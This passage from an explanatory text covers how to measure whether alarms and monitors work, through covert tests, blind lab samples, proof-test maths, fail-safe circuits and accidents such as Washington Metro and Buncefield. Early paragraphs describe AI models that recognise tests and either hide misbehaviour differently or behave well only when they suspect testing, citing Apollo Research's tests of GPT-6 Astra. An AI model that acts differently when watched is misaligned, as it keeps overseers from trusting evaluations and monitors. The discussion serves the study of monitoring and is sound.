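A large number of tests can give a false sense of accuracy. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined about 12,000 covert tests that TSA's Security Operations office had overseen in one year. With that many fair tests, chance would shift the measured detection rate by less than one percentage point. But after comparing tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, GAO found that Security Operations could not ensure the quality of its results. A far smaller set of well-run tests would have been more useful.

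An AI model that recognises a test can distort the result in a similar way. If the model tries less hard to hide its misbehaviour than it would in real use, the monitor will look more sensitive than it is. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, developers will learn little about either the model or the monitor. Apollo Research drew no firm conclusion from its tests of GPT-6 Astra for this reason.

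Testers can check how well their test cases pass for real ones by mixing the two and asking the staff afterwards which were which. If the staff do no better than chance, the tests were probably well disguised. This check is harder with an AI model, because a model that recognised a test might not report it.

### Disguised samples in drug testing

WADA, the anti-doping agency, tests its laboratories with both labelled and disguised samples. In "blind" tests, a laboratory knows that it is handling test samples but not what they contain. In "double-blind" tests, anti-doping organisations send in samples that look exactly like an athlete's. Each laboratory gets 15 blind and 5 double-blind samples a year, according to *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023).

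Five disguised samples can reveal a serious problem but cannot establish that a laboratory is good. Even if all five contained a banned substance and the laboratory found every one, its true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent. The 3/n rule is too rough for such small numbers. If 30 laboratories each found all five, the 150 successes together would suggest an average miss rate of no more than 2 percent, but one of the laboratories could still be weak.

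WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) requires WADA's expert group to recommend that a laboratory lose some or all of its right to test after three independent misses in test samples within 12 months. The limit for false accusations in test samples is two. Misses count as independent only if their causes are unrelated, so several misses from one outdated method would not trigger this rule, although other rules might apply.

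If all 20 yearly samples contained a banned substance and every miss had its own cause, a laboratory that missed 10 percent of them on average would reach three misses in only about one year out of three. WADA doesn't depend on this rule alone, because it also inspects laboratories and has a separate points system.

Test samples exposed failures at Beijing's anti-doping laboratory that athletes' samples alone would not have revealed. WADA suspended the laboratory in April 2016 for up to four months. Lowell (2016), in *WADA suspends China's only anti-doping laboratory for recording erroneous results*, reported that WADA gave no reason, but China's anti-doping agency said the laboratory had produced two false negatives in blind tests the year before. The laboratory had apparently not updated its methods to meet WADA's latest requirements.

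### How likely is the alarm to be dead between tests?

A challenge test shows whether an alarm works on the day of the test. Factory operators also need to know how likely a gas alarm is to not work when a leak occurs, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. Engineers keep this probability low with proof tests, which are scheduled tests meant to find failures that the equipment cannot detect by itself.

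Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures per hour, and T the number of hours between tests. If the alarm was working after the last test, the probability that it has died t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when failures are rare. This probability rises steadily from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one. Its average over the interval is:

average probability of failure on demand = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

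If an alarm has two hidden failures per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that it won't work when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.9 percent. Testing every six months would halve that probability.

This calculation assumes that the test reveals every kind of hidden failure. A proof test that injects an electrical signal behind the sensor, for example, will not reveal a blocked sensor. Suppose the yearly test reveals 70 percent of failures, and the other 30 percent persist until the company replaces the alarm after ten years:

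0.7 × λ × (1 year)/2 + 0.3 × λ × (10 years)/2 ≈ 0.6% + 2.6% = 3.2%

The alarm is now nearly four times as likely to have failed as the simple formula implied, and most of that risk comes from failures the test can't reveal. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, sorts equipment by its probability of having failed into levels that each span a factor of ten. An alarm at 0.9 percent is just inside the range for level 2, while one at 3.2 percent falls to level 1.

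The table shows what happens if the company tests more often or improves the test.

| Test | Average chance that the alarm is dead |
|---|---|
| Yearly, reveals all failures | 0.9% |
| Yearly, reveals 70% | 3.2% |
| Monthly, reveals 70% | 2.7% |
| Yearly, reveals 90% | 1.7% |

Running twelve times as many tests reduces the risk much less than adding one better test a year. Testing with real gas or smoke at the sensor at least once a year would therefore usually be worth the extra trouble.

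A company's own records can hide the problem. Suppose it tests 100 alarms every year for five years. At two hidden failures per million hours, about nine alarms would fail, but a test that reveals 70 percent of failures would find only about six. An engineer who calculated λ from those six, assuming the test was complete, would put the chance of a dead alarm at 0.6 percent instead of 3.2 percent. The company would discover the remaining failures only if somebody took apart the old alarms after replacing them, or if a real leak occurred.

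Testing can also cause failures. If technicians forget to reconnect one alarm in 500 after a test, that alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the average probability of failure. Random failures add only 0.07 percentage points in a perfectly testable alarm that is tested monthly. The technicians who left a circuit breaker open on the MAP aircraft in 2007 made this type of mistake. The λT/2 formula leaves out such mistakes and any rise in the failure rate as equipment ages.

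An alarm can have a low probability of failure on demand and still have low sensitivity. The formula counts only alarms that have stopped working, and a working alarm may miss faint or unfamiliar events.

### Estimating the misses in real use

Tests use events that somebody chose, so they may not show what an alarm misses in practice. To find that out, an organisation has to look for events among the cases that raised no alarm. The simplest way is to check a random sample of those cases.

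Measuring how often an alarm misses rare events takes a lot of work. Suppose a bank's fraud filter lets through 100,000 payments without a flag, and 100 of them are fraudulent. A check of 1,000 random payments from this group would find one fraud on average, and more than a third of the time it would find none. If the filter gives each payment a risk score, and 80 of the missed frauds are among the 5,000 unflagged payments with the highest scores, checking 1,000 of those 5,000 at random would find about 16 frauds on average. The bank should still check some low-scoring payments, because a new type of fraud that the filter does not recognise may well get a low score.

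Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use, avoids the need to check the silent cases. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method works similarly with two detectors that watch for the same events.

Suppose detector A finds 40 events and detector B finds 50, with 25 events in common. B's 50 events serve as a test for A, which found half of them. If the two detectors are independent, A's sensitivity is about 50 percent, and its 40 events are half of all there were:

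total events ≈ 40 × 50 / 25 = 80

Together, the detectors found 65 different events, so about 15 went undetected. Because the counts are small, A's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent, even if the detectors are perfectly independent.

Dependence between the detectors can cause a larger error. If loud or severe events are easy for both detectors to find and faint ones are hard for both, the detectors will agree more often than independent ones would. Statisticians measure this dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that A finds an event when B has found it, divided by the odds when B has missed it. The ratio is 1 if the detectors are independent. The table shows how the conclusion drawn from the same detector records changes with the assumed odds ratio.

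| Odds ratio | Events missed by both | Total events | Sensitivity of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 72.5 | 55% |
| 1 (independent) | 15 | 80 | 50% |
| 3 | 45 | 110 | 36% |
| 5 | 75 | 140 | 29% |

Nobody can tell from these two records which row is correct. Detectors probably tend to find the same easy events, so the estimate that assumes independence is usually best read as an upper limit on sensitivity. If neither detector can detect a whole class of events, the true sensitivity could be far lower. A third detector based on a different principle would reveal some of the dependence, but the analyst would still have to assume something about the events that all three miss.

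The method also requires accurate records. If 10 of B's 50 events were false alarms that A correctly did not report, A actually detected 25 of 40 real events, or 62.5 percent. Someone also has to match the entries in the two logs that refer to the same event, which may be difficult if the clocks differ.

### Signs of drift when nobody knows the outcomes

Sometimes the outcomes arrive months late or never. A bank may not learn of a fraud until the customer reads a statement, and an AI developer may never learn about some of its model's misbehaviour. Such organisations can still compare the alarm's current inputs and scores with those from a period when it worked well.

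Comparing new inputs with earlier ones is a good way to find broken data feeds. If a hospital laboratory starts reporting a blood value in different units, the values will jump, and if a sensor freezes, its readings will stop varying. But with a million records, a statistical test will also detect differences far too small to matter. Even a large change may be harmless. For example, a fraud filter will process many more purchases in December, but it won't necessarily miss more fraud.

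Scores are closer to what the owner wants to know, but a fall in scores, like a fall in the flags for GPT-6 Astra, may mean either fewer events or more missed ones.

Measuring an alarm's reliability requires known outcomes or assumptions about them, however much other data there is. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 payments and flags 100, of which 80 are fraudulent. Its sensitivity, the share of all frauds that it flags, is 80 percent if the unflagged payments include another 20 frauds, but 50 percent if they include another 80. The payments and the filter's scores could be identical in both cases, so any method that used only these would give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that every method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data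 (cases with unknown outcomes) relies on some assumption about how the data have changed.

Analysts often assume that similar cases carry the same risk even when the mix of cases changes. If the alarm's scores are still accurate probabilities, an analyst can add them up to estimate the number of events. In an invented example, 100 flagged cases have an average score of 0.6 and 900 unflagged cases have an average of 0.02. The estimate is then 60 flagged events and 18 missed ones, so the sensitivity is 60 / 78, or 77 percent. If the average unflagged score rises to 0.05 the next month, with the same number of cases and the same flagged scores, the estimated number of misses rises to 45 and the sensitivity falls to 57 percent. But if the alarm screens for fraud, criminals who discover a trick that it scores at 0.02 could commit many frauds without changing the estimate much.

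Another common assumption is that events look the same as before and only their frequency has changed. An analyst can use this assumption to estimate the new frequency, but not to find out whether the alarm has degraded, because it implies that sensitivity has not changed.

Two methods from 2025 try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues look for alternative models that fit the old labelled data about as well as the model in use, then measure how strongly these disagree with it on new cases. The method gives a warning if the disagreement is greater than is normal on old data. This makes sense because models that agree on familiar cases often disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the old data no longer determine the answer.

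*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues) uses labelled data to learn how well signs such as the model's confidence predict a correct answer. It then applies this learned relationship to new, unlabelled cases and tests statistically whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin the user chooses. The margin is an improvement on tests that react to any change, but the signs have to predict correctness in the same way on the new cases as on the old ones.

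Both methods are worth using as early warnings, but neither can detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs the same, such as a new disease with familiar symptoms. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, as the dead gas detector showed. An organisation that needs to know its alarm's sensitivity still has to check the true outcome of some cases, including some that raised no alarm.

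### Where testing runs out

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how reliable a piece of software can be shown to be. They considered requirements such as the limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions in airliners. By the rule of three, supporting that limit would take three billion hours of realistic operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take more than three centuries.

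They also worked out what a long run without failure says about the future. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and that before the run every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, the probability density for λ is now te^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without failure is:

∫₀^∞ te^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = t / 2t = 1/2

So after a year without failure, the chance of another is only about 50 percent. Similarly, an alarm that has passed every challenge test so far, say 299 of them, has about a 50 percent chance of passing the same number again.

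Someone who had good reason beforehand to think the system was very reliable could be more confident afterwards. But most of that confidence would come from the earlier belief, which would need its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini looked at other sources of evidence, including careful development, mathematical proof and backup software written by a separate team. They thought these were useful but saw no scientific way to get from them to a figure as low as one in a billion.

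Simulation can speed up testing, since a computer can present a million artificial fires in a day. But if one real fire in 1,000 differs from the simulated ones in a way that defeats the alarm, the alarm could detect all million artificial fires and still miss at least one real fire in 1,000.

According to its maker, the alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate from such bugs of no more than one per million hours. At that rate, a hundred control rooms running the software would together accumulate almost 900,000 hours a year and could expect nearly one such failure annually.

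Most alarms do not need to meet a standard of one failure in a billion hours. A company needs about 3,000 realistic tests without a miss to show that its alarm misses no more than 1 event in 1,000, which is expensive but often possible. This is harder for software that changes often because, strictly, each update creates a new alarm. Earlier successful tests then count only to the extent that the company can show that the update would not have changed their results.

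## How do designers make an alarm's failure visible?

Designers usually make an alarm send a continuous signal while it is working, such as a small current or a regular message, so that the signal stops or changes when the alarm breaks. This reveals only faults that disrupt the signal, and a broken alarm can appear to work if something else produces the same signal.

### Circuits that carry current when all is well

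Railways have used this principle since the 19th century to detect trains. Engineers divide the track into blocks, and a transmitter at one end of each block feeds an electrical signal into the rails. When a receiver at the other end picks up the signal, it energises a relay, and the signalling system treats the block as clear. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay loses power and the system treats the block as occupied.

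A power cut or a broken wire also stops the signal, so the relay drops and trains stop. Engineers call this fail-safe because the fault delays trains instead of causing a collision. If the signal reached the relay only when a train was present, a broken wire would make an occupied track look clear. The take-off warning on the Spanair aircraft had this weakness, since a loss of current to its relay disconnected the warning.

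A fire alarm panel has to distinguish a fire from a broken wire. In a common design, the panel applies a voltage to a pair of wires that runs past all the detectors in a zone and ends in a resistor. A detector that senses smoke connects a much smaller resistor across the wires. The table uses realistic but invented values of 24 volts, 4,700 ohms for the end resistor and 560 ohms for the detector resistor.

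| State of the circuit | Resistance across the wires | Current | What the panel shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All well | 4,700 ohms | 5 milliamps | Normal |
| Smoke at a detector | 500 ohms | 48 milliamps | Fire |
| Broken wire | No path | 0 | Fault |
| Wires touching | Almost 0 | As much as the panel allows | Fault |

Without the end resistor, no current would flow whether all was well or a wire had broken. But the resistor reveals breaks only in the wires between itself and the panel. If an installer connects a detector on a side branch, that branch can break without changing the current. An installer who leaves the resistor inside the panel gets a "normal" reading even with every detector disconnected. A dust cover left over a detector doesn't change the current either.

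### How a fail-safe circuit lost a train

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train in Washington, D.C., hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people on the moving train, including its operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a track circuit that reported an occupied block as clear.

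Five days earlier, technicians had replaced a part of the circuit and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent before the relay would register a clear track. At that setting, the transmitter also produced stray pulses, which travelled through the metal equipment racks to the receiver. The pulses were similar enough to the real signal to energise the relay even when a train's wheels were diverting that signal. In later tests, the circuit detected trains properly at both 30 and 60 percent power.

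The circuit failed to detect almost every train for five days. An undetected train received no speed command, so its equipment began to stop it, but most trains had enough momentum to coast into the next block, where the system detected them again. On the day of the accident, one train entered the block at only about 25 mph because of congestion ahead and stopped inside it. The system then commanded the train behind it to accelerate to 55 mph.

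As a further safeguard, the control centre's computer compared neighbouring blocks and raised an alarm if, for example, a block in the middle of a train showed as clear. But the centre was receiving about 5,000 alarms a week for blocks that falsely showed a train and another 3,000 for blocks that falsely showed a clear track, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits caused most of these alarms.

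The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor, so if nobody responded within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted them. A symbol on the controllers' screens marked a suspect block, but it disappeared whenever the circuit seemed to be working again. The NTSB found it unclear what controllers were supposed to do about the alarms, and concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision. Repairing the worst hundred circuits would probably have improved safety more than any new alarm.

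Technicians had noticed the circuit flickering between "occupied" and "clear", and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the accident. On the day of the replacement, another team tested the circuit by placing a wire across the rails near the transmitter to simulate a train. The circuit detected the wire, so the team considered the circuit safe. After the accident, investigators found that it detected a wire reliably only at the transmitter end, and not at all in the middle.

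The authority had seen this kind of failure before. In 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, and the operators of the trains behind them braked by hand and stopped about 50 and 20 feet short. Records later showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988. After the near-collisions, the authority told technicians to also test the middle of each circuit. Its engineers wrote a program that searched past data for blocks that cleared less than three seconds after a train entered the next one, which is too fast for a real train. They recommended running it monthly, but a manager later found no records that anyone had. The NTSB included the authority's failure to use the improved test throughout the system in the probable cause.

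The track circuit failed safely when a fault stopped the signal, but dangerously when a fault imitated it. The NTSB points out that a fail-safe design requires the designer to foresee every catastrophic way the system can fail, and a 1980 safety study for the authority had not examined the track circuits' electronics. When technicians tested 1,482 circuits after the accident, they found stray pulses reaching the receiver in 82. The authority judged the pulses strong enough to need correcting in eight of these.

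### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

Software can use a heartbeat, a short message that the alarm sends at regular intervals, in place of a current. A separate program gives a warning if the messages stop. Many modern fire alarm panels work similarly. The panel signals each detector in turn and reports any that don't respond.

The designer has to decide how many missing messages justify a warning. Suppose an alarm sends a message every minute and the network loses 1 in 100 at random. A warning after every missing message would produce about 14 false warnings a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row would cut that to about one every two years and delay a real warning by only two minutes. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller.

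A watchdog timer is a small countdown circuit inside a computer. The main program must keep resetting it. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer or triggers a warning. The timer is separate hardware, so it can keep working when the program does not.

Both methods depend on which part of the software produces the sign of health. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarm program had stalled while most of the system kept running, so a heartbeat from the server would have continued. A safer design has the alarm program send a heartbeat only after it finishes processing a batch of events. A better one still uses a test event as the heartbeat, which has to pass through the whole alarm process.

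Software engineers can detect failures in a monitoring system by using an alert that always fires. In Prometheus, a widely used program for monitoring computer systems, they add a rule whose condition is always true. Prometheus evaluates it along with the real rules and sends the alert to a second program that distributes alerts, which forwards it to an outside service every few minutes. If a crash of either program, a power cut or a lost internet connection stops the alert from arriving, the service pages the engineer on duty. The service has to be outside because a failure that stopped the alerts could also stop a warning sent from the same building.

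The constant alert does not show that the other rules work. If an engineer misspells the name of a measurement in a rule, Prometheus finds no data to compare with the threshold and the rule never fires. The same happens when a server stops sending data, so careful teams add separate rules for missing data. Alerts about real problems may also reach the engineer by a different route than the constant alert does, and a mistake in their route would go unnoticed.

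### A rule that someone must watch the alarm

Operators of the North American grid are now required by law to monitor their alarm software. The rule is TOP-010, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the first version, reproduced in WECC's *TOP-010-1*, Requirement R4 applies to "Each Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority", the organisations that run high-voltage lines and those that keep supply and demand in balance. Each "shall have an alarm process monitor that provides notification(s) to its System Operators", the control room staff, "when a failure of its Real-time monitoring alarm processor has occurred."

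The current version has an "(i)" added to its name. In a November 2016 filing, NERC revised the risk ratings of two other requirements in the rule but did not change R4. *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement* (Coyne, 2018) gives 1 April 2018 as the date the current version became enforceable, almost 15 years after the blackout. A list updated by the compliance company Certrec in October 2025 still showed it as mandatory. A companion NERC rule places the same duty on regional coordinators, such as MISO.

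NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) names heartbeats and watchdogs as suitable monitors and explains that a stalled alarm processor must not disable its monitor. An early draft required an "independent" monitor, but the drafters removed the word for clarity, so a company may use a program within the same control system. This is a reasonable compromise. Such a program could have reported FirstEnergy's stalled alarms at 14:14, because the server it would have run on kept running for another 27 minutes, but it would be useless if the server failed first.

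R4 of NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* sets no time limit for the notification and no schedule for testing the monitor. A company can use evidence such as operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications to show that it complies, although a specification is evidence only that the company has a monitor, not that the monitor works.

### Self-tests and diagnostic coverage

Many alarms also test their own parts. A gas detector may check its memory for errors, measure a known reference voltage and confirm that current is flowing through its sensor, all within a few seconds and without a technician.

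Engineers describe how good such tests are by their diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that they find. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the alarm from working when needed:

diagnostic coverage = dangerous failures found by self-tests / all dangerous failures

IEC 61508 calls coverage of 60 to 90 percent low, 90 to 99 percent medium, and 99 percent or more high. Failures that the self-tests miss stay hidden until a proof test or a real emergency. Suppose an alarm has 20 dangerous failures per million hours, gets a complete proof test once a year, and takes 24 hours to repair when its self-tests find a failure.

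| Diagnostic coverage | Hidden failures per million hours | Average chance that it is dead unnoticed | Average chance that it is under repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 3.5% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 2 | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.09% | 0.05% |

With 99 percent coverage, slow repairs would become the larger problem. If repairs took a week instead of a day, the alarm would be under repair 0.33 percent of the time. That is still better than failing silently for the same amount of time, because the staff would know the alarm was down.

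Engineers usually estimate an alarm's coverage rather than measure it. They list the ways each part can fail, estimate how often each failure happens and decide which ones the self-tests would find. The list omits any failures they didn't think of. Suppose the list for this alarm adds up to 20 failures per million hours and the tests find 18, for a coverage of 90 percent. If the engineers overlooked another 10 that the tests can't find, the true coverage is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent, and the chance that the alarm has failed without anyone noticing is about 5 percent instead of 0.9 percent. The stray pulses in Washington would have been missing from such a list. The manufacturer knew that its amplifiers could produce a continuous stray signal but considered it harmless, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested the equipment for stray pulses.

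Some sensors are much harder to test than others. One common type of gas detector burns a little of the gas on a heated bead and measures the rise in temperature. Vapour from silicone sealants or polishes can coat the bead so that gas no longer burns on it. The wire inside is still intact and passes every electrical test, so only a test with real gas would reveal the problem.

An infrared detector instead shines light of two wavelengths through the air, only one of which the gas absorbs. If only that wavelength weakens, there is gas. If both weaken, the window is probably dirty, and the detector reports a fault. A clogged filter could still keep gas out without dimming either beam, so this check would miss it. These detectors also can't detect hydrogen, which doesn't absorb the light, and a self-test won't reveal that a company has bought the wrong detector.

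### Flags on doubtful readings

A display is misleading if it keeps showing a failed sensor's last value, as control room strip charts did during the 2003 blackout. A safer display removes the number or marks it as doubtful.

The equipment first needs a way to recognise a doubtful reading. Many factory instruments send measurements as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, where 4 is the bottom of the scale. If a wire breaks, the current falls to zero, which no real measurement could produce. If the scale started at zero, a broken wire would look the same as a genuine lowest reading, such as an empty tank.

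NERC lists four reasons a grid operator might doubt a reading: it is outside its expected range, it has not been updated in time, someone entered it by hand, or another check has marked it as invalid. The control room can show these with colours or flags. A time limit on updates would catch a broken link to a sensor, but not a frozen sensor that keeps sending the same number with a new timestamp. Software could catch a frozen sensor by checking whether the value has stopped fluctuating slightly as it usually does, although some correct readings stay the same for hours.

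The flag also has to reach every program that uses the reading. Most programming languages represent a missing number with a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is greater than a threshold returns "false". A simple rule such as "sound the alarm if the temperature is above 60" therefore stays silent when the temperature is missing. The stall warning on Air France 447 went quiet for a similar reason. An alarm that can lose its data needs a third output, "unknown", in addition to "alarm" and "no alarm".

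If its limits are too strict, a display that shows "unknown" in place of doubtful readings will also hide good ones, perhaps in an emergency, when values are far from normal and people need them most. Showing a doubtful number with a clear mark is often better than removing it, as long as no automatic system acts on it, as MCAS did in the 737 MAX crashes.

### How a navigation receiver checks its satellites

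Satellite navigation has one of the most developed systems for warning users about doubtful information. Engineers distinguish accuracy, how close a position usually is to the truth, from integrity, the ability to warn users in time not to use it. A receiver can be accurate to a few metres on almost every flight and still have poor integrity if it gives no warning on the one flight when it is off by a kilometre.

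A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from satellites. Its own clock is imprecise, so every measured distance includes the same unknown error:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver's clock error

The receiver needs four satellites because it has to find four unknowns: the three coordinates of its position and its clock error. With exactly four, it can nearly always find a position that fits all the measurements even if one satellite is faulty, so nothing in the data will show that the position is wrong.

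A fifth satellite provides a check. If all five are working, their measurements agree on one position, apart from small random errors. If one satellite's measurement is wrong by 500 metres, usually no position fits all five. The receiver finds the position that fits best, adds up the squares of the remaining differences and gives a warning if the total is larger than random errors would explain. But it can't tell which satellite is at fault, because the measurements from any four satellites always fit some position.

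With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and check the other five. Five of these six groups include the faulty satellite, so their measurements are inconsistent. The measurements in the group without it are consistent, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and carry on. Clocks are simpler to compare because the only unknown is the time. Two clocks can reveal that one is wrong, and a third can show which.

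Even six satellites may not be enough if they are badly placed in the sky, because a fault in one could shift the calculated position a long way while barely affecting the fit. The receiver therefore also calculates a protection level, which is roughly the largest position error its check could miss. If this exceeds the alert limit, the largest error allowed without a warning, the receiver reports that it cannot guarantee the position, even if it has detected no fault.

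Two other numbers complete the requirement. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding the limit and the warning. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the limit and no warning comes within that time. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets stricter values for aircraft closer to the ground:

| Phase of flight | Alert limit | Time to alert | Maximum integrity risk |
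|---|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 km horizontally | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Near the airport | 1.85 km horizontally | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m horizontally | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

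Nobody could establish a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour by testing alone, since the rule of three would require 30 million hours without a failure. Designers break it into two parts instead. A common assumption is that one of the satellites in view develops a dangerous fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. The receiver must then miss no more than 1 in 1,000 of those faults:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

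The result is only as good as the assumed fault rate, but satellite operators can check that rate against decades of records.

A receiver's own check is usually good enough for the first three rows of the table. For precision approaches, aircraft also need ground stations at known locations, which compare the satellites' signals with the correct distances and send out corrections and warnings.

The receiver's check also works only when faulty satellites disagree with healthy ones. If an attacker jams the signals, the receiver loses its position and reports the loss. But if the attacker transmits a complete set of false signals that all fit the same wrong position, the check passes. Airline crews have often reported such signals near war zones since 2023. To detect them, the receiver needs to compare them with a source that the attacker does not control, such as an inertial navigation system,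 which tracks the aircraft's movements with its own motion sensors.

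## Does a second alarm solve the problem?

A second alarm makes it much less likely that a hazard will occur without a warning, provided that the two alarms fail for different reasons. When a single cause disables several supposedly separate alarms, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In practice, these failures usually limit the benefit of redundancy (extra equipment that does the same job).

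### Either, both or two out of three

Designers can connect two alarms so that either one sounds the horn, or so that both must trigger before it sounds. In the first arrangement, if one alarm is dead, the other can still sound the horn, but a false alarm from either one will also set it off. The second arrangement stops most false alarms, but one dead alarm keeps the horn from sounding at all. In two-out-of-three voting, the horn sounds when any two of three alarms trigger.

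The table applies this to the alarm from the earlier example, which has two hidden failures per million hours, gets a complete test once a year, and is therefore not working about 0.9 percent of the time. The table assumes that each alarm gives a false alarm in 1 percent of shifts and that all faults are independent.

| What sounds the horn | Chance that it can't sound | Shifts with a false alarm |
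|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.9% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Voting reduces both missed alarms and false alarms, which makes it attractive where a false alarm shuts down a whole plant. But the false-alarm figures, like those for missed alarms, depend on the detectors erring independently. If steam sets off one detector, it will probably set off the two next to it.

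A second instrument can also provide a check on the first, as an extra satellite does for a navigation receiver. This works for instruments that give a continuous reading, but not for alarms that are either on or off. A dead alarm and a working one are both silent until there is a leak, so comparing them before then doesn't reveal the fault.

### Why the pair is nine times better and not 86

If each alarm has a chance of about λt of being dead t hours after its test, the chance that both are dead is (λt)². The average over the interval T between tests is:

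(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3

With λT = 0.0175, this comes to 0.01 percent, about 86 times better than one alarm. The improvement is less than the 114 times found by squaring the single alarm's average, because both alarms are most likely to be dead at the same time of year, just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would raise the factor to about 137.

Now suppose that a share β of each alarm's failures comes from causes that disable both. The average becomes:

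((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 10 percent, the first term is 0.008 percent and the second is 0.088 percent. The pair is therefore only about nine times better than one alarm, and shared causes account for more than nine tenths of the remaining risk.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both are dead | Improvement on one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 86 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 47 times |
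| 5% | 0.05% | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.10% | 9 times |
| 20% | 0.18% | 5 times |

If 10 percent of failures have shared causes, adding a third alarm of the same kind would raise the improvement from nine times to ten, provided any one alarm can sound the horn. Adding more copies would not raise it past ten if the shared causes disable them all.

The 10 percent is partly a judgement. The safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist that scores how well a design separates its channels, how different the channels are, and how competent the maintenance staff are. For sensors, the score gives a β between 1 and 10 percent. A plant can hardly check the figure against its own records, because with 100 pairs of these alarms and a true β of 10 percent, it would expect fewer than one shared failure in five years.

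Two alarms can fail together, typically because they share a power supply, contain parts from the same bad batch, or a technician made the same mistake on both.

### The petrol tank at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The British regulators' report, *Buncefield* (Competent Authority, 2011), describes how two protections failed. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising while petrol continued to flow in. The gauge system had three alarms set at successively higher levels, but none could sound because all three relied on the stuck gauge.

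A separate switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm, but it didn't respond either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

When petrol reached the switch, the tank's floating lid was supposed to lift a weight and trigger the alarm circuit. Technicians could test the circuit by raising a lever. The switch worked normally with the lever horizontal, but lowering the lever disabled it, because the manufacturer had designed that position for testing switches that detect a low level. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer did not explain the padlock's purpose, and staff at the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, seem to have thought it was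 there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After a test, the lever could be left down or fall by itself, so a switch that had passed could stop working minutes later.

| | Gauge and its three alarms | High-level switch |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured with | A level gauge | A weight lifted by the floating lid |
| What it did | Alerted a supervisor, who had to act | Closed the valves by itself |
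| Why it failed | It stuck, for reasons nobody established | Nobody had locked the test lever |
| Who maintained it | Motherwell | Motherwell |
| Who kept track of its faults | The depot, in an incomplete log | The depot, in an incomplete log |

The first three rows describe two independent devices whose immediate faults were unrelated. Poor maintenance and supervision let both faults persist. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and the operations manager did not know how often it was failing. In April 2004 the depot learned that an earlier switch on the same tank was not working, but it kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until July.

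The Competent Authority adds that the weakness of each device made the depot depend more on the other. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. A second switch of the same design, tested by the same people, might well have failed too.

Comparing the gauge with the switch would not have helped, because the switch was supposed to stay silent until the tank was nearly full. Later versions of the gauge software could make a better comparison and warn staff if the measured level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

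### Two frozen sensors off Perpignan

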